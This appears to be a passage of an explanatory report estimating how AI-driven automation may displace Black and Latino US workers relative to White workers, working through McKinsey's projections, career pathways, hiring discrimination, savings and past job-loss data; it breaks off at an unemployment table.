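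Workers who go through the same training system can also end up in different jobs. The Philadelphia Fed's *Occupational segregation and the role of the public workforce system* found that the most common training paths in the public programs it examined varied little by race. Yet the paths White participants chose led to wages averaging roughly $5,000 a year more than the paths chosen by Black and Hispanic participants of the same gender.

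Discrimination by employers is another cause. In field experiments, researchers have sent employers matched résumés under different names, and applicants with distinctively Black names have generally received fewer replies. Personal networks can preserve the resulting job segregation even where a manager has no racial or ethnic preference. People often hear about vacancies from relatives and friends, so a warehouse with mostly Latino packers is likely to get more Latino applicants.

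The National Employment Law Project (NELP), a workers' rights group, argues that progress against occupational segregation slowed after 1980 and then stalled, partly because of cuts to the enforcement of anti-discrimination law. NELP also argues that immigration status helps determine a worker's position in the labor market. This matters more for Latino workers, many of whom are immigrants. People without permission to work have little access to licensed professions or government jobs, and limited English rules out much office work. Construction, farm work and cleaning are easier to enter, and in 2024 construction and extraction alone employed 11.3% of Latino workers (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025).

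Where people live also limits the jobs open to them. McKinsey's *The future of work in black America* divided the places where Black Americans live into 13 types of community, from rural areas to large cities, because prospects differ from place to place. A town whose main employer is a distribution center has many packing jobs and few software jobs, regardless of what its residents studied.

### Postal work and government jobs

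Mail sorters have a different history, because Black workers sought out the Postal Service for its good jobs. From 1802 until 1865, federal law allowed only free White people to carry the mail. More Black Americans got postal jobs after the Civil War, and competitive civil service exams later made hiring depend less on a manager's goodwill. Federal offices still segregated and excluded Black workers well into the twentieth century, but many private employers would not hire them for white-collar work at all.

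Postal work still pays comparatively well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts mail sorters' pay at around $57,000 a year, and postal clerks, 42% of whom are Black, earn a little over $61,000. McKinsey estimated in an earlier article that the Postal Service employed about 55,000 more Black workers than expected from their share of the workforce. Most of the decline McKinsey projects is in low-paid jobs, but mail sorting is an exception, and people who have to leave it may struggle to find work that pays as well.

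Latino workers hold 16% of mail sorting jobs and 15% of mail carrier jobs, less than their share of the workforce. The Postal Service generally hires only citizens and permanent residents, which excludes some Latino immigrants. The decline of the mail therefore helps explain the higher projected displacement of Black workers but not of Latino workers.

Black workers' preference for public employment extends beyond the post office. About 16% of Black workers had government jobs in 2025, compared with 13% of White workers. Public administration, which covers the running of government, employed 6.9% of Black workers and 4.5% of White workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Many of these jobs involve processing applications and records, which fits McKinsey's rule for displacement. Black workers hold 36% of the jobs interviewing people to decide whether they qualify for government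 programs. Whether agencies automate such work will depend partly on politics and law, because wrongly refusing someone benefits is a high-stakes mistake.

### Unequal treatment within an occupation

McKinsey's method forecasts risk by occupation and gives everyone in the same occupation the same risk. Discrimination therefore affects the projection only when it changes which occupation someone works in, such as by keeping a Black applicant out of management.

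If a warehouse with 1,000 hand packers, 430 of them Latino, came to need 300 fewer, the method would attribute 129 of the lost jobs, or 43%, to Latino workers. It would give the same figure if the warehouse dismissed its newest employees first and 180 of the 300 were Latino, or if Latino packers had more seniority and lost only 90 jobs.

Workers with the same job title may also do different tasks. One customer service representative may answer routine billing questions while another negotiates with the company's largest clients. If Black and Latino representatives handle more of the routine calls, they face a higher risk than the occupation's average, and the true gap is wider than McKinsey's 3 or 4 points. The gap would be narrower if they handled more of the difficult calls. Measuring this would require records of individual workers' tasks, but McKinsey has data on race only by occupation.

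## How large is a 20 percent difference?

McKinsey's 20% is a relative difference, so its practical size depends on how large the risk is for White workers. If burglars break into 2 of every 1,000 homes in one town and 3 of every 1,000 in the next, the second town's risk is 50% higher in relative terms and one home in 1,000 higher in absolute terms. Gioino and EconoTimes don't report the risk for White workers, but other published figures are enough to estimate it.

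### From a ratio to a number of people

Let w be the chance that a White worker will need a new occupation by 2035. The chance for a Black or Latino worker is then 1.2w. McKinsey's comparisons of particular jobs with the whole workforce imply that Black workers make up about 12% of it and Latino workers about 19%, or 31% together. If everyone else has the same risk as White workers, and the average is McKinsey's 7%, then:

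0.69w + 0.31 × 1.2w = 7%

1.062w = 7%

w = 6.6%

The rate for Black and Latino workers is 1.2 times that, or 7.9%. The difference is 1.3 percentage points, or 13 more people in every 1,000 over a decade. These rates are this report's estimates, and any rates by race that McKinsey publishes should replace them.

The gap looks much smaller when we compare the shares of workers who would not need a new occupation. Those shares are about 93.4% for White workers and 92.1% for Black and Latino workers, so White workers are only 1.4% more likely to avoid needing one.

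The estimate doesn't depend much on the exact population shares. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts Black workers at 12.9% and Latino workers at 19.9% of people employed outside agriculture in 2025, and using those shares leaves the gap at 13 per 1,000. The Bureau's categories overlap, because Latino people can be of any race, but the overlap is too small to matter here. Asian workers' smaller displaced share suggests that they have a lower risk than White workers, but even if they were 20% less likely to need a new occupation, the gap would still be 13 per 1,000.

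Rounding in the headline matters more, because "about 20%" could describe a somewhat smaller or larger ratio. The gap would be 10 people per 1,000 at 15% and 16 per 1,000 at 25%.

### Most of the affected workers are neither Black nor Latino

In a representative group of 1,000 workers, 310 are Black or Latino and 690 are neither. At the estimated rates, about 25 of the 310 and 45 of the 690 need a new occupation. Most of the workers who need one are therefore neither Black nor Latino, even though Black and Latino workers have a higher risk.

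Scaling this up to McKinsey's 11 million gives about 7.1 million workers who are neither Black nor Latino, 2.4 million Latino workers and 1.5 million Black workers. Black and Latino workers make up 31% of the workforce and 35% of those who need a new occupation.

If Black and Latino workers had the same risk as White workers, about 640,000 fewer of them would need to change occupation over the decade. That is roughly one in six of the 3.9 million Black and Latino workers projected to need to do so.

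### How a 9% gap can become a 20% gap

The displaced share of automated hours is only 8% higher for Black workers and 11% higher for Latino workers than for White workers, but new demand then offsets some of the displacement. If it offsets the same amount for each group, the differences between groups stay the same size but become larger relative to the displacement that remains.

In a simplified hypothetical example, displacement removes 20.4% of the work in White workers' jobs and 22.2% in Black and Latino workers' jobs, a 9% larger loss. If new demand then adds 12 percentage points to each, the net declines are 8.4% and 10.2%, and the second is 21% larger.

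| New demand, in points | Net decline, White workers | Net decline, Black and Latino workers | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.4% | 22.2% | 9% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 16.2% | 13% |
| 12 | 8.4% | 10.2% | 21% |
| 16 | 4.4% | 6.2% | 41% |

The absolute gap is 1.8 points in every row. The 12-point figure is invented, chosen because it gives a result close to McKinsey's.

McKinsey's projections of total working hours contain a real example of the same effect. According to Gioino, hours grow by 3.4% for White workers and 2.1% for Black workers between 2025 and 2035, a rate about 60% higher for White workers. If we again assume that automation covers 55% of every group's hours, adding the displaced hours back to this growth gives a rough estimate of the new demand for each group's work.

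| Group | Hours displaced, per 100 worked | Growth in total hours | Implied new demand, per 100 worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | 22.6 | 1.4% | 24.0 |
| Black | 22.0 | 2.1% | 24.1 |
| White | 20.4 | 3.4% | 23.8 |
| Asian | 19.8 | 5.8% | 25.6 |

New demand is almost the same for Latino, Black and White workers. On these figures, hours grow more slowly for Black and Latino workers because automation displaces more of their work, not because they are missing from growing fields. The result is approximate. If automation covered 57% of one group's hours instead of 55%, its implied new demand would rise by about 0.8, which is more than the differences between these three groups.

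New demand exceeds displacement for every group in the table, so the average worker's occupation does not shrink. People need a new occupation only where displacement exceeds new demand. The illustration with 12 points leaves this out by treating each group as if all its members worked in one shrinking occupation.

A slightly more realistic version has two kinds of occupation. In the shrinking ones, automation displaces 39% of the work and new demand adds back 19 points, so 20% of the workers have to leave. In the growing ones, automation displaces 11% of the work, but new demand more than makes up for it, so nobody has to leave. Shrinking occupations employ 33 of every 100 White workers and 40 of every 100 Black or Latino workers.

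| Per 100 workers (invented figures) | White | Black or Latino | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In shrinking occupations | 33 | 40 | 21% |
| Work displaced, in full-time jobs | 20.2 | 22.2 | 10% |
| Workers who need a new occupation | 6.6 | 8.0 | 21% |

In this example, the relative gap is 10% for displacement and 21% for needing a new occupation, both close to McKinsey's figures. The displacement gap is smaller because displaced work includes hours in growing occupations, where losing those hours doesn't force anyone to change occupation. The example's other figures are guesses, so it shows only that McKinsey's two results are compatible.

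### What happens at 6 million or 16 million?

If the 20% ratio holds across McKinsey's national range, the absolute gap grows with the total.

| Workers who need a new occupation | All workers | White workers | Black and Latino workers | Gap per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 3.8% | 3.6% | 4.3% | 7 |
| 11 million | 7.0% | 6.6% | 7.9% | 13 |
| 16 million | 10.2% | 9.6% | 11.5% | 19 |

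The gap is therefore between about 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points. This uncertainty comes from the national total and is unrelated to race.

The ratio might change, however. In the illustration with 12 points of new demand, cutting displacement by 15% for both groups would leave net declines of 5.3% and 6.9%, a relative gap of 29%. Raising displacement by 15% would leave 11.5% and 13.5%, a gap of 18%. Faster automation would thus shrink the relative gap while putting more Black and Latino workers at a disadvantage in absolute terms, so anyone who tracked only the ratio would mistake this for progress.

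### How does race compare with pay?

McKinsey projects a far larger difference by pay than by race. Lower-wage workers are 7.6 times as likely as higher-wage workers to have to change occupation, while Black and Latino workers are about 1.2 times as likely as White workers.

Gioino doesn't say where McKinsey draws the line between lower and higher wages, but Ramírez and colleagues place more than 70% of declining employment in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs. If 70% of the people who need a new occupation also come from those jobs, the risk there is 7% × 0.7 ÷ 0.4, or about 12.3%. If the 7.6-fold difference is between those jobs and the best-paid two-fifths, the risk in the best-paid jobs is about 1.6%. The gap of nearly 11 percentage points is about eight times the estimated racial gap.

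The two ratios are not fully comparable. The wage comparison probably omits the people in the middle, which would make its ratio larger. Pay also depends heavily on occupation, and McKinsey forecasts demand by occupation, so grouping workers by pay comes close to grouping them by forecast demand. Race is much less closely tied to occupation. There are White cashiers and Black lawyers, and such cases bring the group averages closer together.

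Pay probably still accounts for a good part of the racial gap. In the third quarter of 2026, 36% of Black workers and 44% of White workers had management, professional or related jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*. These jobs make up 44% of all employment, so they are a rough proxy for the best-paid two-fifths.

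On the estimates above, the middle fifth of jobs has a risk of about 7.3%. If the 8 in 100 Black workers who are "missing" from management and professional jobs all work in the middle fifth instead, that adds about 0.5 percentage points to the Black rate. If they all work in the lowest-paid two-fifths, it adds about 0.9 points. In these two cases, pay would explain between a third and two-thirds of the 1.3-point gap between Black and White workers.

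That range is a rough guide, because jobs with similar pay can have very different prospects. Health care and social assistance employed 20.6% of Black workers in 2025, compared with 13.4% of White workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A nursing assistant and a cashier may earn about the same, but McKinsey expects demand for health care to grow and demand for retail work to fall. Judging Black workers' risk by pay alone therefore overstates the risk for those in health care and understates it for those in the Postal Service, where jobs pay better than their prospects would suggest.

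Latino workers are also underrepresented in some well-paid industries. Professional and technical services employed 5.2% of them in 2025, compared with 8.9% of White workers. But construction, another field that McKinsey expects to grow, employed 13.4% of Latino workers, compared with 8.6% of White workers.

The gap by education is smaller than the gap by pay, at least in McKinsey's earlier work. Its 2021 study found that Americans without a college degree were 1.3 times as likely as graduates to have to change occupation, while Black and Hispanic workers were 1.1 times as likely as White workers, according to The Hill's *100M workers in eight nations may need to change occupations by 2030*.

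With a ratio of 1.3, education can explain only a limited part of the racial gap. If, hypothetically, 75% of one group and 60% of another had no degree, and only education affected risk, the average risk would be about 4% higher in the less educated group, well short of the 10% in the 2021 study. Graduates also tend to earn more, so the contributions of education and pay to the gap can't simply be added together.

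### Why adjusting for pay answers a different question

Some readers will take the wage ratio as evidence that the racial gap is really a gap between rich and poor. Comparing Black and White workers who earn the same could test part of that claim. If their risks were equal, pay would statistically account for the whole difference, but for every 1,000 workers in each group, 13 more Black workers than White workers would still need a new occupation.

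The unadjusted figure describes how the burden falls across groups as they are now, so it is more useful for estimating how many Black workers will need retraining. The adjusted figure describes the gap that would remain if the groups had the same pay, which is needed to judge whether a program for all low-paid workers would also close the racial gap.

Adjusting for pay can also hide some of the effect of race. Suppose a Black graduate is turned down for management jobs because of her race and becomes a cashier. Discrimination has raised her risk of needing a new career, partly by lowering her pay, so comparing her only with other people on a cashier's pay removes that effect from the results. Statisticians call a variable like pay here a mediator, a step between cause and outcome. Adjusting for schooling raises a similar problem to the extent that race affects which schools people attend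 and whether they can afford to finish a degree.

Because McKinsey's model assigns risk by occupation, adjusting for occupation would erase its gap between Black and White workers. Any gap that remained after adjusting only for pay would reflect the different occupations they hold at the same wage, such as mail sorting instead of skilled construction work.

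## Who has a clear route into a growing job?

A worker whose occupation shrinks may lose years of earnings unless she can move to another job at the same pay. McKinsey estimates that only about 14% of the workers who need a new occupation have an easy move into one.

### How McKinsey grades a pathway

McKinsey calls a possible move from one occupation to another a *pathway*. Ramírez and colleagues judge each pathway by whether demand for the new occupation is growing, how many of the required skills the worker already has, whether the new occupation pays at least as much as the old one, and how long it takes to earn any legally required credential.

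They express the skills condition as a fraction:

Skill overlap = required skills the worker already has ÷ all the skills the new occupation requires

The result depends on the direction of the move. A nurse has most of a home health aide's skills, but an aide has few of a nurse's. McKinsey takes its skill lists from Lightcast, a labor-data company, and ESCO, a European classification. These lists describe occupations, so the model presumably gives every dishwasher the same skills. A dishwasher who worked as a nurse before she emigrated would then score no better than one who left school last year.

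A *direct* pathway leads to a growing occupation with little retraining and no loss of income. A *winding* pathway requires the worker to learn more new skills or accept a pay cut. An *unpaved* pathway involves large skill gaps, lower wages or additional credentials. Both winding and unpaved pathways can involve lower pay, so the difference between them must be one of degree.

Neely (2026), in *The jobs number is the easy part (State of AI)*, reports that a direct pathway takes less than six months of training and the middle grade takes up to two years. Neely, a business adviser in Sydney, took these figures from a newsletter's summary of the McKinsey study.

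### How many workers have a direct pathway?

Of the 11 million workers who need a new occupation, Neely says 14% (about 1.5 million) have a direct pathway, 41% (about 4.5 million) have a winding one, and 45% (about 5 million) have only an unpaved one.

Well-paid workers are much more likely to have a direct pathway to a new occupation. About 10% of those earning less than $38,000 a year have one, compared with almost 40% in the top wage bracket, according to Gioino. Lower-wage workers are also 7.6 times as likely to need a new occupation. If both comparisons use roughly the same wage groups, lower-wage workers are about 11 times as likely to both need a new occupation and lack a direct pathway to one (7.6 × 90% ÷ 60%).

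Low-paid workers who want to move into growing jobs are probably more likely to lack the skills or credentials than to face a pay cut. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 60% of growing employment is in the best-paid two-fifths of jobs, so a cashier would earn more in most growing jobs. Mail sorters, whose jobs pay comparatively well, are more likely than cashiers to face a pay cut.

### Do fewer Black and Latino workers have one?

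The summary line of Gioino's November article suggests that fewer Black and Latino workers "have a clear path out". But the article breaks down direct pathways only by wage, and EconoTimes gives no pathway figures, so the claim seems to be inferred from pay. That inference is reasonable because Black and Latino workers are more likely to be in low-paid jobs, but it implies only a small difference.

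Suppose, using invented percentages, that 70% of the White workers who need a new occupation earn less than $38,000, compared with 80% of the Black and Latino workers who need one. If 10% of the lower earners have a direct pathway, as McKinsey finds, and 23% of the higher earners do, then 14% of the White workers and 12.7% of the Black and Latino workers have one, a difference of only 1.3 percentage points.

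The difference in how many workers need to move matters more than the difference in the share of them who have a direct pathway. On the earlier estimates, 66 in every 1,000 White workers and 79 in every 1,000 Black or Latino workers will need a new occupation. If 14% of those workers in each group had a direct pathway, 57 White workers and 68 Black or Latino workers per 1,000 would have to move without one, a gap of 11. Lowering the Black and Latino share to 12.7% widens the gap to only 12.

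However, pay is an imperfect guide to who has a route into a growing job, because two occupations with the same wage can differ greatly in how much their skills overlap with those of growing jobs. Direct figures by race could show a larger or smaller difference.

### Three possible moves

Kutcher and Catlin describe three moves in detail, all into occupations with growing demand, so the obstacles come from the other conditions or from employers' hiring requirements.

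| Move | Skill overlap | Pay | Credentials | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative assistant to project manager | 58% | Substantial rise | Many employers ask for a degree and a professional certification | Credentials |
| Dishwasher to home health aide | 20% | Little room to improve | About a month of instruction | Skills |
| Packager to production fabrication | 52% | Meaningful rise | None | Training on equipment |

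Administrative assistants already plan, schedule, coordinate and keep records, which is much of what project managers do. They would still have to learn skills such as forecasting, quality management and business development. Kutcher and Catlin consider this gap manageable and see the real obstacle as the degree and the certification, which can cost thousands of dollars and take several years.

Yet employers ask for those two credentials even though the law doesn't require them, and McKinsey's fourth condition covers only legal requirements. Ramírez and colleagues say that credentials in general can "twist or block otherwise viable pathways", but their definitions don't specify whether an employer's preference lowers a pathway's grade. If it doesn't, employers will reject some of the 14% with a direct pathway for lack of a degree.

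A dishwasher who wants to become a home health aide has to learn most of the job, including how to assist patients and check their vital signs. The required course is short, but many employers prefer a nursing assistant credential that takes longer. The pay gain is also small, because 92% of healthcare support jobs are in the lowest-paid two-fifths. McKinsey's pay condition requires only that pay doesn't fall, so a move like this can meet it and still leave the worker as poor as before. Latino workers hold 35% of dishwasher jobs, so the lack of a better route affects them disproportionately.

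Packagers can already lift, operate forklifts and do basic quality checks. Fabrication also requires mechanical assembly, drilling, fine motor skills and training on specific machines. No law or hiring convention keeps packagers out, but they can't easily practice on an industrial drill at home, so they probably need an employer who will train them. Of the three moves, this one matters most for Latino workers, who hold 43% of hand packing jobs.

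The move to project manager may bring the largest gain in pay. Black workers are less well placed to make it because they hold 8.4% of jobs as general secretaries and administrative assistants, well below their share of the workforce.

Even a good pathway doesn't guarantee a vacancy. If a region's fabrication plants hire 200 people while its warehouses lay off 1,000 packers, each packer may have the same 52% overlap, but at least 800 of them will have to look elsewhere.

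### Which credentials are necessary?

McKinsey describes about 85% of growing employment as requiring a credential. The law requires one for 38% of growing jobs, and employers prefer one for another 47%. Both figures must be shares of all growing jobs because they add up to 85%, although Estrada's statement that the 38% applies to "those jobs" could be read as 38% of the 85%.

So "requires" is too strong a word for more than half of the 85%. Employers can legally hire someone without a credential in 62% of growing jobs, made up of the 47% where they prefer one and the 15% where they don't. Kutcher and Catlin call nearly half of the credential problem a hiring convention, but by their own figures the share is 55% (47 out of 85).

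A preference for a degree can still be hard to overcome. An employer with 300 applicants may use degrees to shorten the list without thinking much about whether the job needs one. Job seekers can't tell in advance how strictly a company applies its stated requirements, so many will not apply.

Legal requirements also vary widely. The 38% includes both a home health aide's month of instruction and a registered nurse's license, which takes years. Kutcher and Catlin say legal requirements are concentrated in work where safety and public trust are at stake, so governments will not want to remove all of them.

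Degree requirements affect racial groups differently because Black workers are less likely to have degrees. According to a McKinsey report covered in Workshift's *AI may narrow gateways to the middle class for Black workers*, 74% of Black workers don't have a college degree. Employers that require one exclude all of these workers, including those who could do the job.

### Can workers reach the new jobs?

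About 76% of the growing jobs require in-person work, Gioino reports, because they are in hospitals, on construction sites and in data centers. Distance is not among McKinsey's four conditions, so a worker may have a direct pathway by its definition and still live three hours from the nearest employer.

Most people look for work close to home. About 73% of US workers live and work in the same county, according to *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, 2026). The study is by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, and Opportunity@Work, a nonprofit that promotes hiring workers without degrees. Gioino notes that Americans also change employers less often than they did around 2000.

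Many of the workers who need a new occupation, such as cashiers, packers and mail sorters, already travel to jobs that can't be done remotely, so the 76% figure is less restrictive than it sounds. Home care jobs exist wherever old people live, including small towns. Location is a greater problem for rural workers generally and for anyone who wants to move into chip manufacturing or data center maintenance, which are concentrated in fewer places.

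### Where does the growth go?

McKinsey projects that total working hours will grow between 2025 and 2035 by 1.4% for Latino workers, 2.1% for Black workers, 3.4% for White workers and 5.8% for Asian workers. The average, weighted by each group's share of the workforce, is about 3%, which matches the net gain of 5 million jobs in the national study.

McKinsey bases these projections on today's jobs, according to Gioino, so the calculation probably has this form:

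Growth in a group's hours = Σ (share of the group's hours in each occupation today × projected growth in that occupation)

By this formula, 2.1% is the growth in the jobs that Black workers now hold, not a forecast of how much Black workers will work in 2035.

The distinction matters most for Latino workers. They are younger on average than White workers, so the Latino workforce will probably grow by much more than 1.4% over the decade. If it does, and Latino workers' share of each occupation stays the same, the occupations they hold today will not have enough jobs for all of them, and more young Latino workers will have to enter different fields from their parents. The White workforce is older, and retirements may leave it with more openings than people to fill them.

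Modest changes in the mix of jobs could close the gap. If demand fell by 20% in one set of occupations and rose by 10% in another (both figures are invented), every 1% of a group's hours that shifted from the first set to the second would add 0.3 percentage points to the group's growth rate. Black workers would need to shift a little over 4% of their hours to match the 3.4% projected for White workers, which would still mean several hundred thousand people changing occupation.

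### Who works in the fields that attract AI investment?

Gioino reports that White workers are 30% to 50% more likely than Black or Latino workers to work in the fields where McKinsey expects AI investment to concentrate, such as semiconductors and robotics.

As with the 20% headline, the absolute difference depends on how many people work in these fields, and Gioino doesn't give that number. If these fields employed 4% of White workers, they would employ about 2.7% to 3.1% of Black and Latino workers, a gap of around one worker in 100.

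The comparison may matter more for wealth than for employment. A semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars and needs relatively few people to run it, so much of the return goes to shareholders and to well-paid staff who receive company stock. Workers in other occupations can benefit too, including the construction laborers who build the plants and data centers, more than half of whom are Latino. If McKinsey doesn't count construction among the investment fields, its comparison leaves out this benefit.

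### Does hiring discrimination make a pathway harder?

A worker who changes occupation usually has to convince an employer who has never seen her work to hire her. McKinsey assigns the same pathways to every worker in an occupation, but employers may not treat those workers the same way.

Researchers measure this with résumé audits, the matched-application experiments mentioned earlier. In one of the largest, published in 2022 as *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. The companies contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively White names.

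Companies contacted roughly a quarter of all applicants, so an applicant with a White name would need about 40 applications to get 10 replies, and one with a Black name would need about 44. The gap varied widely between companies, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the replies that applicants with Black names lost.

Other experiments have found more discrimination. In 2017 Lincoln Quillian, Devah Pager and colleagues combined 24 field experiments carried out since 1989. White applicants received 36% more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants and 24% more than Latino applicants. The researchers found no decline over time in discrimination against Black applicants.

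The two results differ partly because Kline and his colleagues tested only very large companies, which often have formal hiring procedures. Both probably miss some discrimination, since an interviewer can still turn down an applicant who gets a callback. But people who find work through friends or a former manager never go through this kind of screening.

The audits compare applicants with equivalent qualifications. A Black packer and a White packer whose skills overlap equally with fabrication work can still have different chances of being hired. Labor shortages could narrow that difference by leaving employers with fewer applicants.

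### Who can afford months without pay?

Kutcher and Catlin acknowledge that someone with modest savings or a child to care for may sensibly turn down training that would pay off over ten years, because she can't manage the first few months. But McKinsey's four conditions don't include savings.

A worker who earns $38,000 a year gives up $19,000 before tax if she trains full-time for six months. If the new job pays $5,000 more, she needs almost four years to recover her lost wages, even if the course is free. Six months is Neely's upper limit for a direct pathway, so even workers with this grade, the best one, could lose this much. Evening courses and paid apprenticeships would reduce the loss.

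A worker of 30 has decades to recover the cost of changing careers, while one of 62 may retire first. Older people are also less interested in changing jobs, according to *The skill gap is holding back the workforce*, Becker's Hospital Review's summary of a McKinsey survey of 9,560 US adults. Nearly 60% of respondents aged 18 to 24 were willing to change jobs. Among people open to a change, 45% cited the need for new skills as an obstacle, and some mentioned a lack of time.

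Black and Latino households tend to have less money to fall back on. In a 2020 working paper, *Wealth, Race, and Consumption Smoothing of Typical Income Shocks*, Peter Ganong, Damon Jones and colleagues used bank account records to study how households responded when an employer's monthly payroll rose or fell. After the same drop in income, Black households cut their spending 50% more than White households did, and Hispanic households cut theirs 20% more. Differences in wealth explained nearly all of these differences in spending cuts.

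The research covered ordinary monthly fluctuations in pay. Six months without wages would strain a household far more, so the results probably understate how much savings affect the decision to retrain. They also suggest that two workers with the same job and the same pathways may make different choices because only one has savings.

Workers also have to know that a pathway exists. For *Pivots Without Pathways*, Fuller, McKittrick and colleagues (2026) spent two years studying how low-wage workers and community college students find and use career information. They say careers are increasingly a series of pivots in a fragmented job market. A dishwasher doesn't have McKinsey's table of skill overlaps and may never consider half of the occupations in it.

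### What happens if the stepping-stone jobs shrink?

McKinsey grades moves between two occupations, but many people without degrees reach better jobs in several steps. Heck and colleagues studied these sequences of moves among the more than 70 million US workers who have no four-year degree but have learned skills in other ways, such as on the job, in the military or at community college.

They used data on wages, skills and past moves to sort occupations by the part they play in a career. *Origin* jobs are entry-level, *Gateway* jobs pay more and teach skills that help workers move up, and *Destination* jobs are the well-paid jobs people often reach in the end. A cashier might become a customer service representative, a Gateway job, and later a human resources assistant or a sales representative. In the past ten years, more than 23 million workers without degrees have moved between occupations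 on the way to higher pay.

The researchers then measured AI exposure with data from Anthropic on which tasks AI can do and which people use it for. They called an occupation highly exposed if it ranked in the top quarter. By that standard, 15.6 million workers without degrees are in highly exposed jobs, and nearly 11 million of them are in Gateway jobs. Almost 8 million of those Gateway workers are in six occupations. Many of the exposed workers are in clerical and administrative roles. Only 51% of the pathways between Gateway and Destination jobs are not highly exposed.

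If Gateway occupations shrink, people who have never worked in them would also be hurt. If a phone company needs half as many customer service representatives, its cashiers would have fewer chances to learn office skills, even if demand for cashiers stays the same. McKinsey's count of 11 million would not include these cashiers because they don't need a new occupation, even though they would find it harder to leave the one they have.

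AI could also have the opposite effect. High exposure need not mean fewer jobs, and Heck and colleagues point out that AI could help people learn technical jobs faster. A computer support specialist without a degree might solve problems that used to require a more experienced colleague. The 51% is a share of pathways rather than of the people who use them, so it doesn't measure how many careers are at risk.

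Workers without degrees hold 43% of the highly exposed jobs, roughly in line with their share of the workforce. But they make up 67% of the workers who are both highly exposed and poorly placed to cope with losing a job, based on their savings, skills, location and age. There are about 3.5 million of them.

Heck and colleagues give no figures by race, but the earlier McKinsey report found that Black workers depend on gateway jobs. According to Workshift, one in eight Black workers without a degree had moved into a gateway job or a better-paid "target" job within five years. Black and Latino workers are also overrepresented in customer service jobs. If those jobs disappear, both groups will lose employment and a common way into better-paid work.

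## What do employment records show about Black and Latino workers and job loss?

Employment records can show how Black and Latino workers fared when jobs disappeared in the past, and whether they are already losing work to AI. The long decline of manufacturing hurt Black men more than White men, but competition from Chinese imports after 2000 hurt Black workers less than White workers. Black unemployment is far above White unemployment, as it has been for decades, but the Black rate fell over the past year while AI spread. The clearest sign of an AI effect is among workers in their early twenties, but it comes from a study that doesn't split its main results by race.

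### Who finds work again after losing a job?

Every two years the federal government surveys people who lost a job because their employer closed or moved, had too little work, or eliminated their position. It calls them displaced workers, although displacement as McKinsey uses the term doesn't have to involve layoffs.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), 3.3 million people lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 that they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, about two-thirds of them were working again. The table compares the groups with those in the previous edition, *Worker Displacement* (2024).

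| Share working again | January 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 64.1% | 66.9% |
| Latino | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| Black | 72.7% | 60.9% |
| Asian | 63.5% | 85.3% |

Black workers had the highest reemployment rate in 2024 and the lowest in 2026, probably in part because the samples are small. The 2024 figure for Black workers represents 298,000 people, but the survey covers only about 60,000 households nationwide, so the figure probably rests on little more than 100 responses. That year, 92.5% of the Black men were back at work but only 44.6% of the Black women, an implausibly large difference. The Bureau describes the 12-point fall for Black workers as little change, meaning that it could be due to chance, and so could the 6-point gap between Black and White workers in 2026.

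Black workers made up 11.6% of the people who lost jobs they had held for at least three years between 2021 and 2023, and Latino workers made up 17.6%. Both figures are slightly below their shares of the workforce. They exclude another 3.7 million people who lost jobs they had held for less than three years.

Many people who find work again earn less. In January 2026, 49% of those who had gone from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier. These figures combine workers of all races.

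The share of people who had lost government jobs and were working again fell from about 90% in January 2024 to 58% in January 2026. This matters more for Black workers, who are more likely than White workers to have government jobs.

### How did the decline of manufacturing affect each group?

In *Torn Apart?* (2021), the economist Eric Gould compared US metropolitan areas that lost more of their manufacturing jobs between 1960 and 2010 with areas that lost fewer. Some other local problem could have hurt both factories and workers, so he also used a standard method to predict each area's decline from its original industries and national trends.

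Gould estimates that the decline lowered Black men's wages by 14.7% and their employment rate by 5.9 percentage points. White men lost less, so the gap between the two groups widened by 13% in wages and 4.3 points in employment.

In 1960, 21% of Black men worked in manufacturing, compared with 28% of all men, so a forecast based only on who held factory jobs would have suggested that losing those jobs would hurt Black men less. But Black men gained more from working in manufacturing. In 1970 it paid them 15.7% more than retail did, after adjusting for age and education, while it paid White men 9.9% more. The loss of factory jobs can also lower pay elsewhere, as former factory workers compete for other jobs. Gould measures the combined effect of everything that shrank manufacturing, including imports, so his estimates do not isolate the effect of automation.

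Black workers fared better when imports from China surged after 2001. In *Racial and Ethnic Inequality and the China Shock*, Kahn, Oldenski and Park (2022) divided the growth of imports in each industry among groups according to the jobs they held in each local area in 2000. McKinsey similarly divides its national forecast among groups by occupation. By the paper's measure, Black people were 15% less exposed to the imports than White people, mainly because they lived in different places. Latino people were 21% more exposed, because they worked in the kinds of manufacturing that faced the most competition.

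Kahn and her colleagues found that between 2005 and 2018, the share of people with manufacturing jobs fell by 2.4 percentage points less for Black people than for White people, and by 2.8 points more for Latino people than for White people. For each one-unit rise in import exposure, the share with jobs outside manufacturing rose by 3.8 points for Black people, fell by 2 points for Latino people, and did not change for White people.

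Altogether, the imports narrowed the employment gap between Black and White people by about 3 points. Latino workers' position relative to White workers worsened, especially around the recession that began in 2007, but had recovered by 2018.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that Black workers benefited from already being well represented in education and health services. They still are, and McKinsey expects health care to grow, so Black workers may again adjust better than one would expect from their current jobs. But Chinese imports mostly hurt factory towns with largely White populations, while cashiers and customer service representatives work almost everywhere.

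By contrast, an earlier surge of imports, this one from Japan, hurt Black workers disproportionately because manufacturers began to require more skills, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. This precedent may be more relevant, because McKinsey finds that employers require or prefer credentials for most growing jobs.

### What is happening to unemployment now?

In November 2026, 6.4% of Black workers, 4.5% of Latino workers and 3.5% of White workers were unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). All three rates were lower than a year earlier.

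| Unemployment rate | Nov. 2025 | Jan. 2026 | Sept. 2026 | Oct. 2026 | Nov. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
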